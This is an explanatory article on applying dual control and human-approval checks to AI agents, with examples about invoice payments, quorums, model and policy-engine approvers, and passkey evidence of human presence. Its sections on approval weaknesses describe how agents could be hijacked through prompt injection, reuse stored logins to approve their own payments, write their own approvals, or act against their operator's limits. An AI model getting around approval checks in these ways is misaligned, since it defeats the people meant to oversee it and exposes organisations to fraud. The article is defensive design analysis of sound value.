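# Dual control for AI agents and proof of human approval

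## What is dual control, and what changes when the actor is software?

Dual control is a rule that a sensitive action needs two independent parties, neither of whom can complete it alone. Armed forces use it for nuclear weapons, banks for large payments, and operators of cryptographic systems for their most valuable keys. It is meant to prevent one person's error or dishonesty from causing harm on its own.

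Sensitive actions are now often started by an agent, which is software built on a language model that acts through tools such as a mail client, a file system or a bank's payment interface. Developers have responded by adding approval steps, in which the agent pauses until an approver, usually a person, allows or refuses its next action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey by Wang and colleagues in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of runtime approval. Vendors tend to describe the step as a second factor, like the phone code entered after a password. Whether that description is accurate depends on conditions that the older dual control rule could take for granted because it applied only to people, who are physically present in a way software is not.

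### The family of rules

The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires at least two authorised people at any task that touches the weapon, each able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. In missile launch rooms, the launch switches were too far apart for one person to turn both. Banks use a similar rule called maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle, in which one employee enters a payment and a different employee releases it.

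Split knowledge applies the idea to secrets. Two or more custodians each hold a component of a cryptographic key, and none of them can learn anything about the whole key from their own component alone. Separation of duties is broader and looser. An organisation divides the steps of a process among different people so that nobody can both commit a fraud and hide it. For example, the employee who adds suppliers to the register does not also pay them. The employees who do these two jobs may never handle the same transaction, whereas dual control requires both parties to take part in the same action.

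Computer security had adopted the idea by 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* as separation of privilege. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more secure than a lock that needs one, because different holders can keep the keys apart, so no single accident or betrayal opens it. Saltzer and Schroeder counted programs as possible key holders, along with people and organisations, so software could already be one of the two parties. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the rule as "dual authorization", control AC-3(2), in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. An organisation chooses certain commands, and the system executes them only after two authorised individuals have approved. NIST gives insider threats as the reason for the control and suggests rotating the duty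 so that the same two people have less opportunity to collude.

The term has started to appear in lists of controls for agents. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* lists "Dual-Control for High-Risk Categories" and "Human Approval Gate for Sensitive Actions" separately under human oversight. It names the two controls without explaining them, but it is right to separate them. One person's click is an approval gate, and it becomes dual control only if the person and the agent really are two parties.

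### Assumptions that rest on bodies

For example, a company might use an agent to read and pay supplier invoices. The agent has prepared a transfer of 4,800 euros. Company policy requires dual control for payments of that size, so a second party has to agree to the transfer before it goes through.

If a clerk had prepared the transfer, the policy would have several safeguards without having to specify them. The clerk and the manager are two people, and neither can be copied. They sit at different desks, so an intruder at the clerk's desk does not automatically gain access to the manager's. The clerk prepares payments at roughly the pace at which the manager can read them. Both have names and jobs and could be prosecuted, so each has a reason to refuse when something looks wrong. Written rules barely mention these safeguards because there was little need to when people did both jobs.

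Start with the copies. The company could launch a second instance of the same model, give it the same instructions and have it check the first instance's work. The log would then contain two approvals from two processes. But a flaw in the model, or a misleading line in the invoice, is likely to affect both in the same way, and the company would have counted one judgement twice. (Whether a second agent of a different make can ever count is a harder matter.)

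Dual control needs two separate parties, and that separation fails when people share their logins with agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body that maintains login standards, told NIST that the practice is "functionally equivalent to giving another person your password". Every audit log then records the agent's actions as the person's, and an investigator cannot work out afterwards which of the two was responsible. Members of the foundation reported this practice at private equity firms, whose AI assistants log in to document stores and email. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, describes a similar case in which an agent runs on an employee's own computer under the employee's local account. Such an agent can impersonate the employee and do everything the employee has permission to do.

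This can defeat the rule in the invoice example. If the clerk's and manager's logins are both stored on the machine where the agent runs, the agent can enter the payment with one and release it with the other. The bank's software will record these actions as coming from two principals (parties it can identify and give permissions to), so the payment will meet every formal condition of maker-checker even though one piece of software performed both steps.

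Even when the logins are secure, agents can produce requests faster than people can review them. A manager who spends thirty seconds on each payment can review 960 in an eight-hour day without a break, and an agent can prepare that many in minutes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, predicts that people will face thousands of authorisation requests and approve them by reflex. NIST compares this with attacks on ordinary logins in which the attacker sends push notifications until the victim accepts one. It argues that agents that ask too often train their users into the same habit with no attacker involved. The problem grows with the number of agents per person. At an industry conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the technology chief of iProov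 spoke of people with more than a hundred agents working for them. iProov sells face verification and so has a commercial interest in the issue, but far fewer agents would be enough to overwhelm a reviewer.

Rotation of duties and the fear of dismissal deter people because people have something to lose. An agent has no job or liberty to lose, so any remaining deterrence has to act on the people who deploy it, and that requires a record of who they were. A panel at the same conference noted that a whole body of law on delegation exists, but that its makers had estate agents and other human representatives in mind. NIST's remedy is to give each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the person or system that operates it, so that a log can distinguish an action by a manager's agent from one by the manager.

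The last difference is vulnerability to prompt injection, which has no close counterpart among clerks. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them. Prompt injection means placing text in that stream so that the model treats it as an instruction. The text may come from whoever is typing to the agent (direct injection) or from a web page, email or invoice that the agent reads (indirect injection). A forged invoice can deceive a clerk too, but the forger still has to deceive the manager, who is a different person with different habits. Two copies of one model reading the same invoice have the same weaknesses.

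An agent can also go wrong without a prompt injection. In October 2026 NIST and two other US agencies published incident-response practices for organisations that train and evaluate agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these define a control incident as significant *uninstructed* action by an agent against its operator's limits, such as an unauthorised financial transaction. The definition excludes actions that a prompt injection produces, because an adversary instructed them. Investigators may need that distinction, but it makes no difference to dual control. The second party should be able to stop the 4,800 euros from going to the wrong account whether a forger steered the agent or the agent went wrong by itself.

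### Factors, challenges, signatures and digests

Systems that cannot observe a person directly have long relied on authentication factors, which are pieces of evidence about who is at the other end. They are usually classified as something a person knows (a password), has (a phone or a security key) or is (a fingerprint). Requiring two kinds makes impersonation harder, but only if obtaining one doesn't help an impostor obtain the other. Kodathala and colleagues give the standard counterexample. Someone who types both a password and a one-time code into the same fraudulent web page gives the fraudster both at once, so the second factor adds no protection against that fraudster.

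A password is also the same every time, so anyone who sees it once can reuse it. With a challenge, the service sends a new random number each time, and the user's device returns an answer computed from that number. Someone who sees the answer can't reuse it, because the next number will be different.

The answer is usually a digital signature. The device holds a private key, *sk*, which it never gives out, and the service holds the matching public key, *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the device computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with the public key can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns yes only if the private key produced *s* for exactly that message. No known method can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key. A passkey is a key pair like this for one service, with the private key held in an authenticator such as a phone, laptop or security key. The authenticator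 signs both the challenge and the web origin that requested the signature, so a signature obtained by a lookalike site does not work on the real one.

A digest is a short fingerprint of some data. SHA-256, a common digest function, turns an input of any length into 256 bits. If the amount in the payment order changes from 4,800 euros to 4,801, the new digest has no visible relation to the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different orders with the same digest. A device that signs an order's digest has therefore, in practice, signed the order. European payment law already requires something similar for online payments, where the payer's code must be valid for only one amount and one payee.

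A valid signature proves that something used the private key, but not that a person did, let alone that the person knew what the message was.

### Independence and the agent's reach

Authentication factors protect because they are independent, and whether they are independent depends on the adversary. Ordinary logins defend against a remote thief, but an approval step should be designed on the assumption that a prompt injection or a fault has turned the agent itself against its owner.

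Kodathala and colleagues define Reach(*A*) as the set of everything that a compromised agent *A* controls. It contains the agent's memory and context, every tool it can call and every output it reads, every surface it can read or write (including the chat with its owner), the machine it runs on, and any credential stored on that machine. The test is whether an adversary with all of this can complete the approval without the approver. An approval is *readable* if the adversary can observe or reconstruct an accepted response, *forgeable* if it can compute one, and *answerable* if the response travels over a channel in Reach(*A*). Their list of weaknesses also covers what the approver sees and whether an approval can be used for a different action or a second time. A mechanism passes if, when the user is honest, every adversary with realistic computing power has only a negligible probability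 of getting an action to run without the user's approval. They call a mechanism with any of the listed weaknesses "single-factor with respect to the agent".

A passkey on the finance manager's laptop is a good second factor against a remote thief who has bought her password. If the invoice agent runs on the same laptop, however, the passkey is within the agent's reach and adds no independence against it. The same is true of an authenticator app whose secret is stored in a file the agent can open. A passkey on the manager's phone, which the agent cannot operate, does add independence, even though it is the same type of factor. This judgment of the laptop passkey is arguably a little strict, because some laptops have a secure chip that requires a fingerprint before it signs, which the agent cannot supply. But the agent may still control when the request appears and what the screen shows around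 it, and a fingerprint given under those conditions is weak evidence that the manager agreed.

A reply in the agent's own chat does worst by this measure, because the agent writes the question and can also write in the place where the answer arrives. Kodathala and colleagues point to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a two-week exercise in which Shapira and colleagues had testers play attackers against working agents. The agents had little besides names and messages in a conversation to tell their owner from a stranger, and they asked for confirmation in the same place. They lacked an out-of-band check, meaning one made through a device or channel they could not reach.

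The practical benefit of a separate device is less settled than the definition suggests. In trials with simulated approvers, Kodathala and colleagues found that a second device added no measurable benefit over a confirmation that trusted code displayed on the agent's own machine. By their analysis, the on-machine version loses its independence only when the machine itself is compromised. The case for a separate device therefore depends on how likely an agent is to gain control of its host, which does not seem far-fetched for an agent with a command line and an employee's full permissions. They also point out that independence is not sufficient, because a manager with a well-isolated phone can read a truthful description of a bad payment and still approve it.

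### The questions NIST asked

In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds worked examples of security standards with industry, sought public comment on the problem. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to bind an agent's identity to a person's so that the person can authorise what the agent does. They asked separately how to make an agent's actions non-repudiable, meaning that nobody can credibly deny them later, and how to tie those actions back to a human authorisation. They also asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action or convey what it intends, and how to limit the harm after a successful injection. The proposed project would cover agents inside enterprises and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

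Galluzzo (2026), who leads NIST's digital identity programme, reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that over 600 formal submissions were made in response. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* says a summary of the comments has since appeared on the project's resource hub. (US federal agencies now use "SI", for super intelligence, to mean AI.)

NIST's August post also draws on those comments. It acknowledges that many practitioners regard a human in the loop as a fundamental control, but it warns against relying on one. People who face too many requests stop reading them, and their approvals then no longer support accountability, which was the reason for asking. The post adds that agents can use requests for human input to obtain a person's passwords or other sensitive information. NIST issued ten design tenets on 27 October 2026. According to Biometric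 Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat each agent as an accountable identity distinct from the people it works for, and involve people when the stakes rise. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not yet satisfy all ten.

To tie an action "back to human authorization", as Booth and colleagues put it, a company has to settle whether the second party is independent of the agent, whether a person was present, and whether that person approved this action. These questions are easily confused. For the 4,800-euro payment, a fraud-screening service on separate servers might be independent of the agent without involving a person. The manager who touches her security key at nine to log in to the payment system is present, but she has not seen the invoice that the agent processes at eleven. Even if she reads the payee and the amount, agrees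 with both, and types "yes" into the agent's chat, the company cannot later distinguish her message from one that the agent wrote.

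## Which combinations of people and agents amount to two independent parties?

If an agent signs in with its owner's login, the two cannot count as independent parties, because the owner's later approval only uses the same login again. So the agent needs its own credential before it makes sense to ask who should approve its actions.

### A credential for the agent

Many agents have no credentials of their own. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes coding agents that inherit whatever access tokens they find in the developer's files, and anyone who holds such a token can use it from any machine. The paper cites a study by the security firm Astrix of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools. Of these servers, 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a service issue limited permissions that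 expire.

A passkey would be much harder to steal, but it needs a human gesture for every signature, so an agent working alone cannot use one. Ganesan's design gives the agent something close to a passkey. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps the keys in secure hardware and signs requests for the agent, which never handles a key. The software that launched the agent reads the service's address from the live network connection and passes it to the authenticator. The model cannot influence that address, so a misled agent cannot obtain a signature for a site where nobody gave it a credential.

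The design has four keys:

- The *approver key* is a person's ordinary passkey. The person uses it to sign mandates (permissions given in advance) and to approve single actions.
- The *agent credential key* belongs to one agent at one service and is useless at any other. On a developer's machine it lasts until the mandate expires or someone revokes it, and in the cloud it lasts for one task.
- The *identity key* identifies the authenticator itself, for the life of the device or cloud environment.
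- The *evidence key* signs a record of each action that the authenticator allowed or refused, so the agent does not write its own log.

An ordinary passkey signature contains two flags, one for a gesture (user presence) and one for a PIN or biometric check (user verification). Neither makes sense for software. Ganesan replaces them with *mb*, meaning that the agent is acting within its mandate, and *ha*, meaning that a human approved this specific action. When *ha* is set, the agent's signature must come with the approver's own passkey signature over a digest of the same data. The service can check that signature itself, so it does not have to trust the flag. It also checks a counter that must rise with every use. If the counter has not risen, someone may have copied the key.

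If the 4,800-euro transfer arrives with only *mb* set, the agent is acting alone under a permission that somebody gave it earlier. If *ha* is also set, the transfer meets the technical minimum for dual control, because the bank holds signatures from two keys and the agent could have produced only one of them.

Ganesan has not built the system, and the security analysis is informal. On most laptops, the authenticator can identify the program that asked for a signature only through a software check, which an intruder with administrator rights can defeat. Ganesan wants a named human to approve every high-risk action, but the design allows that person to be the same user who gave the agent its task.

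### The instructing user or someone else

Whether an approver counts as a second party depends on what the company is worried about. The table assumes the agent has its own credential and cannot operate the approver's channel.

| Who approves the agent's proposal | Hijacked or faulty agent | Fraud by the user who instructed it | That user's honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructing user | Protects | Does not protect | Rarely protects |
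| A different person | Protects | Protects unless the two collude | Often protects |
| *m* of *n* people | Protects | Protects unless enough of them collude | Often protects |
| A second agent or model | Protects if it fails differently | Weak | Sometimes protects |
| A fixed policy engine | Stops what the rules forbid | Stops what the rules forbid | Stops what the rules forbid |

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to pay the week's invoices, and one of them contains a hidden instruction to send the money elsewhere. The agent obeys, but the clerk sees an account she doesn't recognise on her phone and refuses to approve the payment. She and the agent were two independent parties here because the hidden instruction influenced only the agent.

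Now suppose the clerk owns the account. She tells the agent to pay it, the agent prepares the payment, and she approves it on her phone. The bank receives the same two signatures as before, but only one person made the decision. The agent might refuse a plainly fraudulent order, but it relies on what the clerk tells it, and she can say that the supplier is genuine. An honest mistake can get through too. If she copied the account number wrongly into her instruction, she will probably check the payment against the same wrong number. She may still catch an error by the agent or notice an absurd total.

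*Quantifying Trust* (2026) contains a rule that mixes these roles. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) covers jobs that an assistant agent requests for a person, possibly with an underwriter who takes on the risk for a premium. With *A*, *H* and *U* for the signatures of the agent, the human and the underwriter, the condition for release is

ReleaseAuth = *A* ∧ (*U* ∨ *H*)

The formula requires the agent's signature and one more, from either the person or the underwriter. The agent and the person can release together, which protects against a hijacked agent but not against fraud by the person. The agent and the underwriter can also release together without the person, though an underwriter who pays for losses at least has a reason to refuse. When a person makes the request without an agent, the formula treats *A* as satisfied, which removes dual control because one signature from either the person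 or the underwriter is then enough.

GitHub, the largest host of shared software projects, has a stricter rule. Programmers there propose changes in a pull request, which others review before it is merged into the project. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, can write one when a user asks. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, the user's approval of a Copilot pull request does not count toward the required number, and another reviewer has to approve it. In a May 2026 version of the documentation, GitHub explicitly told users who had asked Copilot for a pull request that they could approve it, but that someone else also had to approve it before it was merged.

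GitHub in effect treats Copilot and its user as one author, which is the right way to count if the worry is a dishonest or careless programmer. Otherwise, anyone barred from approving her own code could have Copilot write it and then approve it as a reviewer. The rule applies only where a project requires approvals, and it does not cover every step that needs a person. By default, a person must also press a button before Copilot's changes can trigger automated workflows, which may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's instructions for that button do not exclude the person who gave Copilot the task.

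A second person helps only if the system requires both people to approve. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing systems of agents, distinguishes *all-of* authority, where every relevant principal must agree, from *any-of* authority, where one is enough. Its example of all-of is a purchase that needs the requester's authorisation, the manager's approval and a release of budget by finance. All-of is the default, and a designer who wants any-of must declare it and define who qualifies. If a system applies any-of without anyone having chosen it, it will carry out actions that a required principal never authorised.

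### Quorums

If the only permitted approver is ill, nothing gets approved. A quorum avoids this by naming *n* people and accepting the agreement of any *m* of them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers quorums as "multi-party approval" for a short list of operations. The list in AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* includes opening access to a specially protected backup vault and importing a root certificate for payment keys, which determines what other keys the service will trust.

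AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* defines the requester as "the individual or entity" making the request. When a requester attempts a protected operation, AWS holds it and emails the approvers, who have 24 hours to respond in a separate web portal. Failure to respond counts as rejection. Once *m* approvers agree, AWS runs the operation automatically with the requester's permissions. Approval therefore gives the requester no new permissions, but the requester needs it to use the ones it has for protected operations. This definition doesn't rule out an agent as requester, and an agent with suitable permissions would fit the role well, since it could propose a restore but not complete one on its own.

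According to AWS's *Update an approval team*, an approval team must have at least three approvers and an approval threshold of at least two. AWS also recommends setting the threshold below the size of the team, so that one absence doesn't block every request. Team approval causes delay, and AWS advises against it for operations that cannot wait, which include most of what an agent does in a day.

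### Models and fixed rules as approvers

A second model can review code faster than a second person. On 1 September 2026, GitHub began letting Copilot's code reviewer, which until then had only commented, submit approvals that count toward the number a project requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) says the feature is off by default, but administrators can enable it for a whole organisation or a single project and limit it to certain files. Like a person's approval, Copilot's lapses if anyone adds code afterwards.

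GitHub's announcement sets no separate condition for changes that Copilot wrote. If Copilot's approval counts there too, a project that requires one approval could accept a change that two instances of the same product wrote and approved, even though the approval of the person who requested it would not count. A company that uses the coding agent and wants dual control should either leave automatic approval off or require at least two approvals, so that one has to come from another person.

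An approving model from a different maker shares fewer weaknesses with the agent, so it adds protection against mistakes that only the agent would make. Kodathala and colleagues found that models did far better as approvers when trusted code described the action to them. But a model that reads the same invoice as the agent still receives the forger's text. It also cannot be held responsible for its decision. If it approves a fraudulent payment, an investigator will look for whoever put it in charge of approvals, and that person never saw the payment.

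Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which lets developers add rules and approvals to agents, does not count a model's advice as human approval. The rule comes from ADR 0030, a design decision that also ties each approval to a digest of the action. Kodathala and colleagues ran Microsoft's implementation and confirmed that model output could not satisfy a stage reserved for a person. A model can still comment, which may help the person decide. This seems better than letting it approve, at least where the second party's job is to take responsibility.

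A fixed policy engine has the opposite strengths. It is a program that compares a proposed action with written rules. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines one as a function

authorize(*T*, *P*, Π) → (*D*, *L*)

where *T* is the tool call with its parameters, *P* the agent's identity and limits, and Π the set of rules. The decision *D* is allow, deny or escalate, and *L* is a signed log entry. The function has to return the same decision whenever its inputs are the same, so no model may take part in the evaluation. It must deny if the agent's identity has expired or the rules are unavailable. The platform must also make it impossible for the call to run without an "allow", since a policy engine that the agent can go around is no second party at all.

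An engine like this cannot be persuaded, and repeating a request does not change the result. It can be a true second key in the sense of Saltzer and Schroeder, who accepted programs as key holders. But its rules cover only what the people who wrote them anticipated. A rule that caps payments at 5,000 euros will allow a fraudulent payment of 4,800 euros, and a rule that allows only known suppliers will allow a fake invoice from a known supplier. The real second party is whoever wrote the rules, who made a decision about payments in general but did not review this one.

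For that reason developers mostly use the engine to determine when a person must decide. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends sorting actions by risk with fixed logic, and warns against leaving the sorting to a model that reads the same untrusted content as the request. Hostile text could lead such a model to classify a dangerous action as harmless, so nobody would be asked to approve it. AWS permits a model's assessment as an additional input if fixed rules then check it. In Microsoft's sample code for its toolkit, the program applies a rule that sends the deletion of a user record to people, at least two of whom must approve it within 30 minutes.

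### Separate channels and separate persons

A separate channel stops the agent from producing the approval itself, but it takes a second person to keep one person's fraud or mistake from being enough to authorize an action. Designers can easily provide one of these safeguards and believe they have provided both.

A manager who starts a payment on her laptop and confirms it on her phone uses two channels. This protects her against an agent that has taken over the laptop, but the company still depends on one person. If two managers each type "approved" into the agent's chat, two people have approved the payment, but only through a channel the agent can reach.

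AWS (2026) announced on 27 May that each approver in a quorum voting on a request concerning protected backup vaults must now enter a six-digit code, which AWS sends to the approver's registered email address. The code makes it harder to vote with a stolen login, but it does not add people to the approval team. It also adds little protection against an agent that has access to the approvers' email, which is a real limitation for a company whose agents sort its email.

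AWS's guidance on agents lists single-reviewer, multi-reviewer and out-of-band approval as options for high-risk operations, with the choice depending on the company's risk policy. These options are better understood as defenses against different threats. An out-of-band request to one person protects against a hijacked agent, while a second reviewer protects against a corrupt or mistaken first reviewer. A company would want both for a large payment.

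### How much a second reviewer adds

The usual argument for a second reviewer is arithmetic. Suppose that each reviewer misses a share *p* = 10% of bad actions, and that their misses are independent. Both then miss

*p*² = 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

All the percentages in this calculation are illustrative, and nobody measured them on real approvers.

Independence is a strong assumption. Some bad actions are hard for everyone to spot, and some reviewers share a source of information that is wrong. Let β be the share of each reviewer's misses that has a common cause, so that when it affects one reviewer it affects the other too. Reliability engineers use the same simplification, known as the beta-factor model, for backup pumps and generators that can fail together. The chance that both reviewers miss becomes approximately

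β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With β = 0.3, the probability that both reviewers miss a bad payment is 0.03 + 0.07² = 0.0349, or about 3.5%. Out of 1,000 bad payments, about 35 would get past both reviewers, compared with 10 if the reviewers were independent. About 30 of the 35 would get through because of the common cause.

A third reviewer barely helps if the common cause affects all three:

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Two reviewers miss | Three reviewers miss |
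|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 9.0% | 9.0% |

The result cannot fall below β*p*, however many reviewers the company adds. At β = 0.3, adding a third reviewer lowers the result from 3.5% to 3.0%. Keeping two reviewers and reducing β to 0.1 lowers it to 1.8%.

Two copies of one model that read the same invoice have the same weaknesses, so they belong near the bottom of the table. If β is 0.9, adding the second copy reduces misses from 10% to 9%. A model from another maker, or one that reads the payment order but not the invoice, should do better. The size of the improvement has to be measured, because models from different makers are trained on overlapping data and may make similar mistakes.

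Two managers can have the same problem if both read a summary that gives the supplier's name but not the account number. If only the account number is wrong, both will miss the error however carefully they read. When half of each manager's misses come from gaps in the summary, β is 0.5 and the pair misses 5.3%. The company can fix this by having one manager work from the original invoice or call the supplier on a phone number the company already had. The common cause of people's misses is often in the paperwork and can be removed, but for two copies of a model it is built into the model itself.

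The formula also holds *p* constant, so it may overstate the benefit of a second check. A manager who knows that a colleague will check the payment may read it less carefully herself.

Quorums also weaken dual control. Under a two-out-of-three rule, a bad action passes if any of the three possible pairs of approvers misses the problem. Even if all three vote and each independently misses it with probability *p* = 10%, the chance that at least two miss it is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or 2.8%. For two out of five it is 8.1%, only slightly better than the 10% for a single reviewer. Adding approvers makes approval more convenient but less safe unless the threshold also rises.

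Giving weight to refusals is another remedy. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) sets out a voting rule with three outcomes. The system rejects a proposed change if anyone with a veto rejects it, or if the number of rejections reaches a limit *r*. Otherwise, it approves the change if approvals reach a quorum *k* and escalates it if they don't. With five independent reviewers, *k* = 2 and *r* = 2, and a system that waits for all five votes, a bad action passes only if at least four reviewers miss it, which happens about 0.05% of the time. Good actions will also fail to pass more often. For riskier changes, the paper also calls for more diversity among those who approve, which is a way to lower β in the formula above.

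Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance, for example from camera footage. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority have *separately* verified and confirmed it. The software that proposes the match does not count as one of the two, and an official who signs after only glancing at a colleague's signature has hardly verified the match separately. The Act allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, so the rule may not cover some of the most consequential uses.

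The rule does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed the duties for this class of high-risk system, which were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 and lists biometrics among the fields it covers.

### Changing the approvers, and emergencies

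A company can require three signatures for a payment and still depend on one person if that person can edit the list of signatories, lower the threshold, rewrite the policy engine's rules or switch off the approval step. An agent running with that person's permissions can change all of these settings too. Changes that weaken dual control therefore need approval from two independent parties.

AWS applies this to its approval teams, which it calls "self-protecting". An administrator can request a new approver or a different threshold, but the existing team has to approve the change in another 24-hour session. Newly invited approvers then have a further 24 hours to accept, during which the old team stays in charge. AWS also includes the link between a team and a backup vault in its list of protected operations, because otherwise an administrator could detach the vault without changing the team.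 However, the administrator chooses the first team alone, and it becomes active once everyone invited has accepted. That first choice deserves review by a second person, which the software does not require. The staff directory also deserves such a review, because AWS takes the approvers' identities and email addresses from it.

GitHub gives administrators more freedom. Since March 2026, they can let Copilot's automated workflows run without a person clicking to approve them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that the click protects secrets but slows down testing, and that some projects will accept the risk. It describes the option as a setting for a project's administrators and mentions no second approval for changing it. Administrators also control whether Copilot can approve pull requests, but a company can forbid this centrally,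 overriding individual projects. Similarly, the *Architecture Decision Records* for Microsoft's toolkit include a decision that policy rules set at a lower level cannot cancel a prohibition set at a higher one. Central prohibitions like these narrow the problem to a few senior administrators, whose changes most need a second person's approval.

The opposite risk is a lock-out, in which so many approvers leave that the team can no longer approve even the changes needed to fix it. AWS counts an approver as inactive after two or more sessions without a response, and has a separate recovery procedure for teams that fall below their threshold. In March 2026 it added test approvals, which let administrators check that approvers are still reachable before a real request comes up. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) gives staff turnover, wrongly chosen approvers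 and declining engagement as reasons to run these tests.

Companies are most tempted to make an exception to dual control for emergency access. A crisis may leave no time to gather a quorum, so companies often set up an account or procedure that lets one trusted person override the controls. *SARC* illustrates any-of authority with a hospital where any senior clinician can authorise an exception. This can be the right choice, because a patient may die while two doctors look for each other, but it gives up dual control for as long as the override is open. If the override covers everything, anyone who obtains that one credential can bypass the ordinary rule.

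If an intruder takes over a company's main AWS account, the company can use a clean recovery account to request its backups. AWS sends the request to an approval team and opens access only after a minimum number of approvers agree. The approvers and the recovery account must already exist outside the account the intruder controls. Waiting for a second approver usually adds little to the time it takes to restore a company's data.

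To handle emergencies, a company can let one person stop an action while still requiring two to start one. In Ganesan's design, an administrator can revoke an agent's credential without a second person's approval, which is sensible because an agent that stops too early usually does less damage than one that stops too late. But stopping can also do harm. AWS requires team approval to revoke access to a restored backup, and a company would not want one person, or one agent with that person's permissions, to be able to cut off that access during a recovery.

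## What can prove that a person was present?

Software that enforces a quorum rule counts approvals but cannot detect who gave them. When two approvals arrive for the 4,800-euro transfer, the bank needs evidence that people gave them.

### Four claims about an approver

An approval from the finance manager could support any of four claims, in rising order of strength:

1. *Some person acted.* Somebody touched a device at that moment.
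2. *An enrolled person acted.* It was the manager, or at least someone whose fingerprint or PIN her device accepts.
3. *She saw the action.* Her screen showed the true payee and amount.
4. *She meant it.* She understood the transfer and wanted it to go through.

Passkeys follow the World Wide Web Consortium's *Web Authentication* (2026), a standard whose third version became final in August. It defines user presence (a gesture), user verification (a PIN or biometric check) and user consent, which means that the user has read and understood the prompt and agrees to the request. A passkey signature has flags for presence and verification, but none for consent. A service therefore has to infer whether the manager agreed from her gesture and from what her screen showed at the time.

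W3C notes that user verification does not identify anyone to the service. It only suggests that the same user made each verified signature, and the standard treats everyone who has stored a fingerprint on a device or knows its PIN as a single user. If two managers approve payments on a shared tablet, user verification can't show the bank which of them was present.

### What a passkey signs

Suppose the bank asks for the manager's passkey before it releases the transfer. The exchange has six steps:

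1. The bank's server generates a random challenge of at least 16 bytes, stores a copy and sends the challenge to her browser. It also states whether it requires, prefers or discourages user verification.
2. The browser assembles the *client data*, which contains the type of operation, the challenge and the web origin that made the request. It computes a SHA-256 digest of this data and passes only the digest to the authenticator.
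3. The authenticator looks for a key that belongs to the bank's domain. If it has one, it asks the manager for a gesture.
4. After the gesture, the authenticator assembles its own *authenticator data*. This consists of a 32-byte digest of the domain, one byte of flags and a four-byte counter.
5. The authenticator joins the two pieces and signs them.
6. The server checks the challenge, the origin, the domain, the presence flag and the signature. It also compares the counter with the last value it stored, to detect copied keys.

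With H for the digest function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end, the signature is

*a* = H(domain) ‖ flags ‖ counter

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *a* ‖ H(client data)).

The signed string is normally 37 + 32 = 69 bytes long. It includes the flags, so switching one on after signing invalidates the signature.

The user verification setting in the first step is "preferred" by default. With that setting, a server that follows the standard accepts a signature whether or not the verification flag is on, so anyone who can touch the manager's security key could approve the transfer. A company that wants evidence that an enrolled person was present has to choose "required".

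None of the 69 bytes describes the transfer unless the bank computes the challenge from the transfer details, much as Yubico's *Using WebAuthn for Signing* proposes for files. Many security keys have no screen, so the browser displays the prompt. A passkey signature alone can therefore support the first two claims but not the third or fourth.

### Evidence behind the flags

The flags are statements by the authenticator. According to W3C, a signature asserts that the authenticator has established "to the best of its ability" that the user is the one who created the key. That ability varies by product. The standard allows software-only authenticators, including ones that keep their keys on a server.

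W3C also specifies *virtual authenticators*, which let developers test login pages automatically without anyone touching a security key. One setting determines the result of every presence test, and another determines the result of every verification. With both settings on, the software produces valid signatures with the presence and verification flags on, even though no person is involved. A bank would reject these signatures only because it had never registered the key that made them, so when somebody registers a key, the bank has to find out what sort of device holds it.

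Hardware attestation supplies that information. The manufacturer of a security key gives it a separate attestation key and a certificate. When the manager registers the device, the device creates a new key pair for the bank and signs the new public key with the attestation key. The bank traces the certificate back to a manufacturer it trusts and reads a 128-bit number that identifies the model. It can then look up how that model stores its keys and what certification it has. If the model sets the presence flag only after a touch, the bank has a reason to trust the flag in every later signature. Without attestation, the bank has no evidence that the model number is correct.

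NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) recommend attestation for federal enterprise systems and leave it optional elsewhere. The stricter advice seems right for approvals of an agent's actions, because the agent that the approval is meant to constrain is software and may run on the approver's own computer.

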